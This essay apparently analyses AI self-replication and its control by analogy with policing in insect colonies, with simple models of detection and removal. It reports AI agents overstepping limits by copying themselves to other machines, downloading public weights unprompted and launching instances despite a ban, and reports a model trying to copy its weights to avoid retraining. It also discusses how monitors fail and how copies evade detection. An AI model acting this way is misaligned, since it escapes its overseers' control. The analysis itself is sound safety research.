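The idea that machines might evolve dates back at least to 1863, when Samuel Butler wrote a letter to a newspaper titled "Darwin among the Machines". In 2023 Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between armed forces will act on AI systems much as natural selection does, and will favour systems that deceive people and gain power. In the same year the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considered whether humans and AI systems could become parts of a new kind of individual, as free-living cells once did.

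*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) shows that tiny language models can reproduce with heritable variation. Hintze gave them a short program that trains a new model to repeat that program, and errors in the repetition passed to the next generation as mutations. A model that copies its weight file, however, produces identical descendants, so selection has no variation to act on and the lineage cannot evolve.

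Copying errors are mostly harmful, so selection tends to reduce them. In one of Hintze's experiments, the models' own code included a line that mutated their weights, and twelve populations independently disabled it. They kept replicating but stopped adapting.

Policing and restraint in insect colonies evolved through selection over many generations. A lineage of exact copies has no variation for selection to act on, so it could not evolve the restraint that policing produces in honeybee workers or better ways of escaping detection. But people introduce variation when developers release new versions and users retrain public models, and the versions that people find useful spread.

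Hintze compares models with viruses, bacteria and self-replicating programs, not with social insects. The analogy between insect colonies and AI agents is untested and has some obvious weak points.

Hamilton's rule predicts behaviour only where selection has acted on the genes behind it. It therefore gives no reason to expect copies of a model to help each other as the cells of a body do, even though their identical weights suggest a relatedness of 1. Developers train models to carry out tasks and follow instructions, and have not selected them for spreading their weights. Copies may cooperate well because they respond alike to the same instructions, or they may work against each other because two users have given them opposite goals.

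A developer is also not much like a queen. A queen gains when the colony raises her sons instead of her workers' sons. A developer that sells access to a model usually earns more when more authorised copies are running, but it wants to keep the power to decide who may make copies.

Workers enforce most of the monopoly in a large insect colony. Developers, cloud companies and the owners of individual machines enforce the limits on AI agents, which makes them more like the *Diacamma* gamergate, who patrols her nest and seems to lose control as the colony grows. Automatic monitoring can cover far more than an ant can, but a developer cannot monitor machines that run weights it has published.

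### Incapacity

Ant workers without ovaries cannot lay eggs, so colonies need neither policing nor queen pheromone to stop them. The equivalent for AI agents is to keep weights, passwords and computing power out of their reach.

Incapacity often blocks one route and leaves another open. A *Diacamma* worker without gemmae cannot mate, but she can still lay male eggs. Claude and GPT models ordinarily cannot reach their own weights, which their developers lock, but in tests by Air and colleagues some of them could still install a different model. A model installed by Claude would not be Claude, but it could carry on with the instructions Claude left it.

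Access to public model weights cannot be restricted or withdrawn, so any incapacity has to come from a shortage of suitable machines. In some runs, the agents downloaded the weights from a public website instead of sending them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested it.

That shortage is shrinking. Qwen3.5-122B needs about 119 gigabytes of storage and two of the expensive processors that data centres use. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one and produced working copies more often. If Zhou and Freeman are right about television boxes, the possible hosts expand from a small set of specialised servers to a very large number of household devices, most of which nobody monitors.

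A model that cannot access its weights might try to train a replacement on its own output. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pretrained models available. After about two days on a rented data-centre processor, the child model had roughly a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Larger models would cost much more to replace this way, and Hintze expects each further generation to lose more of the parent's knowledge. Withholding a large model's weights is therefore still an effective barrier to reproducing it, though cheaper hardware could weaken that barrier.

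Incapacity also has a drawback, as it does for a queenless ant colony whose workers have no ovaries. An agent that manages a company's servers needs to move large files, install software and start new processes, and copying itself requires the same abilities. Removing them makes the agent safer but much less useful. Operators can limit the loss by granting access for one task at a time, which is more like the temporary infertility of a honeybee worker than the permanent sterility of a fire ant worker.

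### Deterrence

Policing discourages honeybee workers from laying eggs because the eggs seldom survive. The corresponding policy for AI would be to find and delete unauthorised copies so reliably that making them achieves nothing.

Deletion discourages copying only if copying costs something. Let *s* be the chance that a copy survives, *V* the value of a surviving copy to whoever wants it, and *c* the cost of an attempt. Copying is worthwhile if

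*sV* > *c*

If the benefit of a surviving copy is a thousand times the loss from attempting to make one, defenders have to remove more than 99.9 per cent of copies before the attempt stops being worthwhile. Honeybees have the same difficulty, because one laying worker does very little harm to a large colony.

Raising *c* may therefore work better than hunting for the last few copies. Honeybee workers eat eggs laid by their nestmates and also attack nestmates with active ovaries. An operator could similarly shut down the agent that made the copy and withdraw its permissions. This would deter an agent only if it behaves differently when it expects to be shut down. Neither Air and colleagues nor the other replication studies described here measured whether removing copies makes a model attempt fewer. Deterrence may work better on people, who can lose money or go to prison for releasing a self-copying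 agent.

Policing AI agents also requires telling authorised copies from unauthorised ones. The mark on a honeybee queen's eggs works as long as workers cannot easily copy it. A queen's signals can fail when workers forge them, as Cape bee parasites do by making queen pheromones.

The problem is worse for software, because a copied file includes every mark inside the original. A watermark in the weights could show which model a copy came from but not whether anyone had permitted it. Proof of permission has to be stored outside the file, for example in a register of approved machines or in a digital key that stays on one machine. The owner of a television box is unlikely to check the register or the key.

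Agents that police copying must not share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. When a honeybee queen dies, all her workers lose the same signal, and policing stops across the colony. Similarly, if copies of one model watch over each other, a flaw that leads one to make unauthorised copies might lead another to overlook them. If two inspectors each miss 10 per cent of unauthorised copies, only 1 per cent get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 10 per cent do when they make the same mistakes.

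Detection is imperfect even without a shared flaw. Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI agents searching its records for security incidents had missed a set of relevant transcripts that included a further incident. Copying a model leaves traces, such as very large file transfers and unusual processor use, but these stand out less at companies that work with AI, which move models around every day.

### Why removal alone may not be enough

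Suppose that *a* new unauthorised copies arise in each generation from authorised agents or from people, and that each unauthorised copy leaves *m* successors on average before someone removes it. The next generation then contains *a* new copies plus *m* for each existing one. If *m* is below 1, the expected total stops changing when

*N* = *a* + *mN*, so *N* = *a*/(1 − *m*)

With ten new copies per generation, the totals are as follows.

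| Successors per copy (*m*) | Expected total per generation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 |

Every lineage dies out in this case, but new ones keep starting, so the total never reaches zero. If *m* is 1 or more, the expected total grows without limit.

Better removal lowers *m*. Reducing *m* from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the total from 100 to 20, but if *a* then rises from 10 to 50, the total returns to 100. If *a* keeps growing by 10 per cent per generation, the total eventually grows at the same rate for any *m* below 1. Even perfect removal, with *m* at zero, leaves the *a* copies that have just appeared.

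The growth of *a* is plausible because people are using more and more agents. If one session in ten million led to an unauthorised copy, 100 million sessions a day would produce ten copies a day, and a billion sessions would produce 100, with no change in the agents' behaviour.

Air and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how *m* could exceed 1. In their experiments, copies of Qwen3.5-122B went on to attack further machines, and 10 of 114 runs at the second step produced a working copy. At that rate, a copy that made 12 attempts would leave more than one successor on average. Successful copying took 30 to 60 minutes, so 12 attempts would take 6 to 12 hours if failures took as long. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to notice an intruder.

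For now, the true value is probably much lower, because real machines have defences and a copy would have to find suitable machines itself. But low success rates offer little reassurance if copies can keep trying. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested an AI-driven worm in an isolated network. The worm's individual attempts were also fragile, but it had no single point of failure and could retry difficult targets until it succeeded.

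The formula also assumes that successors are no better at spreading than the average copy. Suppose 95 of 100 copies leave no successors and five leave ten each. The average of 0.5 looks safe, but if those five spread because of something in their weights or instructions, all 50 successors inherit it, and the next generation has 500 if each also leaves ten. The Cape clone similarly descends from a single worker. Defenders therefore need to know both the average and which copies are spreading.

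### Self-restraint

Removal lowers *m*, while self-restraint mainly lowers *a*. In AI models, self-restraint consists of trained dispositions, such as refusing to break into a computer, and rules that developers publish, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec.

Insects offer limited support for relying on AI agents to restrain their own copying, because honeybee workers' restraint in laying eggs seems to owe much to policing, and many workers start laying when the queen dies.

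Trained restraint in AI models is also conditional. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of an overloaded service on a group of linked computers. Nobody told the agents to copy anything, but launching more instances was a normal way to handle the load, and most did so. In a second version, the researchers added a sentence forbidding the agents to use the group's resources. In a third, they also warned that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. Each model was run ten times in each version.

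| Model | Runs with new instances, no ban | With the ban | With the ban and the shutdown warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B, without step-by-step reasoning | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Claude models complied perfectly with the ban, but their results table shows Claude Sonnet 4 launching instances in every run. They also conclude that the threat of shutdown can weaken restraint, but for o4-mini the difference between 20 and 30 per cent is a single run, which is no evidence either way. The results show more clearly that the same sentence stopped one model completely and hardly affected another.

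In a separate scenario, an outside process kept shutting down instances while the agents had to keep their service available. Claude 3.7 Sonnet launched more instances than necessary in 70 per cent of runs, compared with none in the overload test. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a response to a threat to the agent's survival, but the agent may have been following its instructions to keep the service running too zealously. It also did not copy its weights. Claude and o4-mini ran on their developers' computers throughout, and the new instances were only more programs connected to them. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

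Other evidence also suggests that restraint varies with a model's situation. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out of its developer's control in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after training on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the comparison group was 0.5 per cent. Written reminders may not help much either. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that such reminders gave only superficial protection when agents' behaviour drifted as the agents added to their own memory and tools, though that test did not concern copying.

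Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its restraint by training it further. Insect workers cannot be retrained, but a mutation can have a similar effect by making a honeybee anarchic. Anarchic workers stay rare partly because colonies full of them do badly. A model that has lost its restraint may work just as well for the person who retrained it, so nothing comparable keeps such models rare.

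Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened their own rules on replication. Anthropic's safety policy once treated the ability to replicate as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version removed that trigger. OpenAI moved replication to a list of research topics, where it no longer affects whether a model is released. Both changes came while models' measured ability to replicate was rising.

Even unreliable refusals reduce the rate of copying. At the third step of Air and colleagues' chain, Qwen3.5-122B refused 327 of 421 runs and produced six working copies. To leave more than one successor on average, a copy would need 16 attempts if refusals are excluded and 71 if they are counted. At the second step, however, the same model refused none of its 114 runs.
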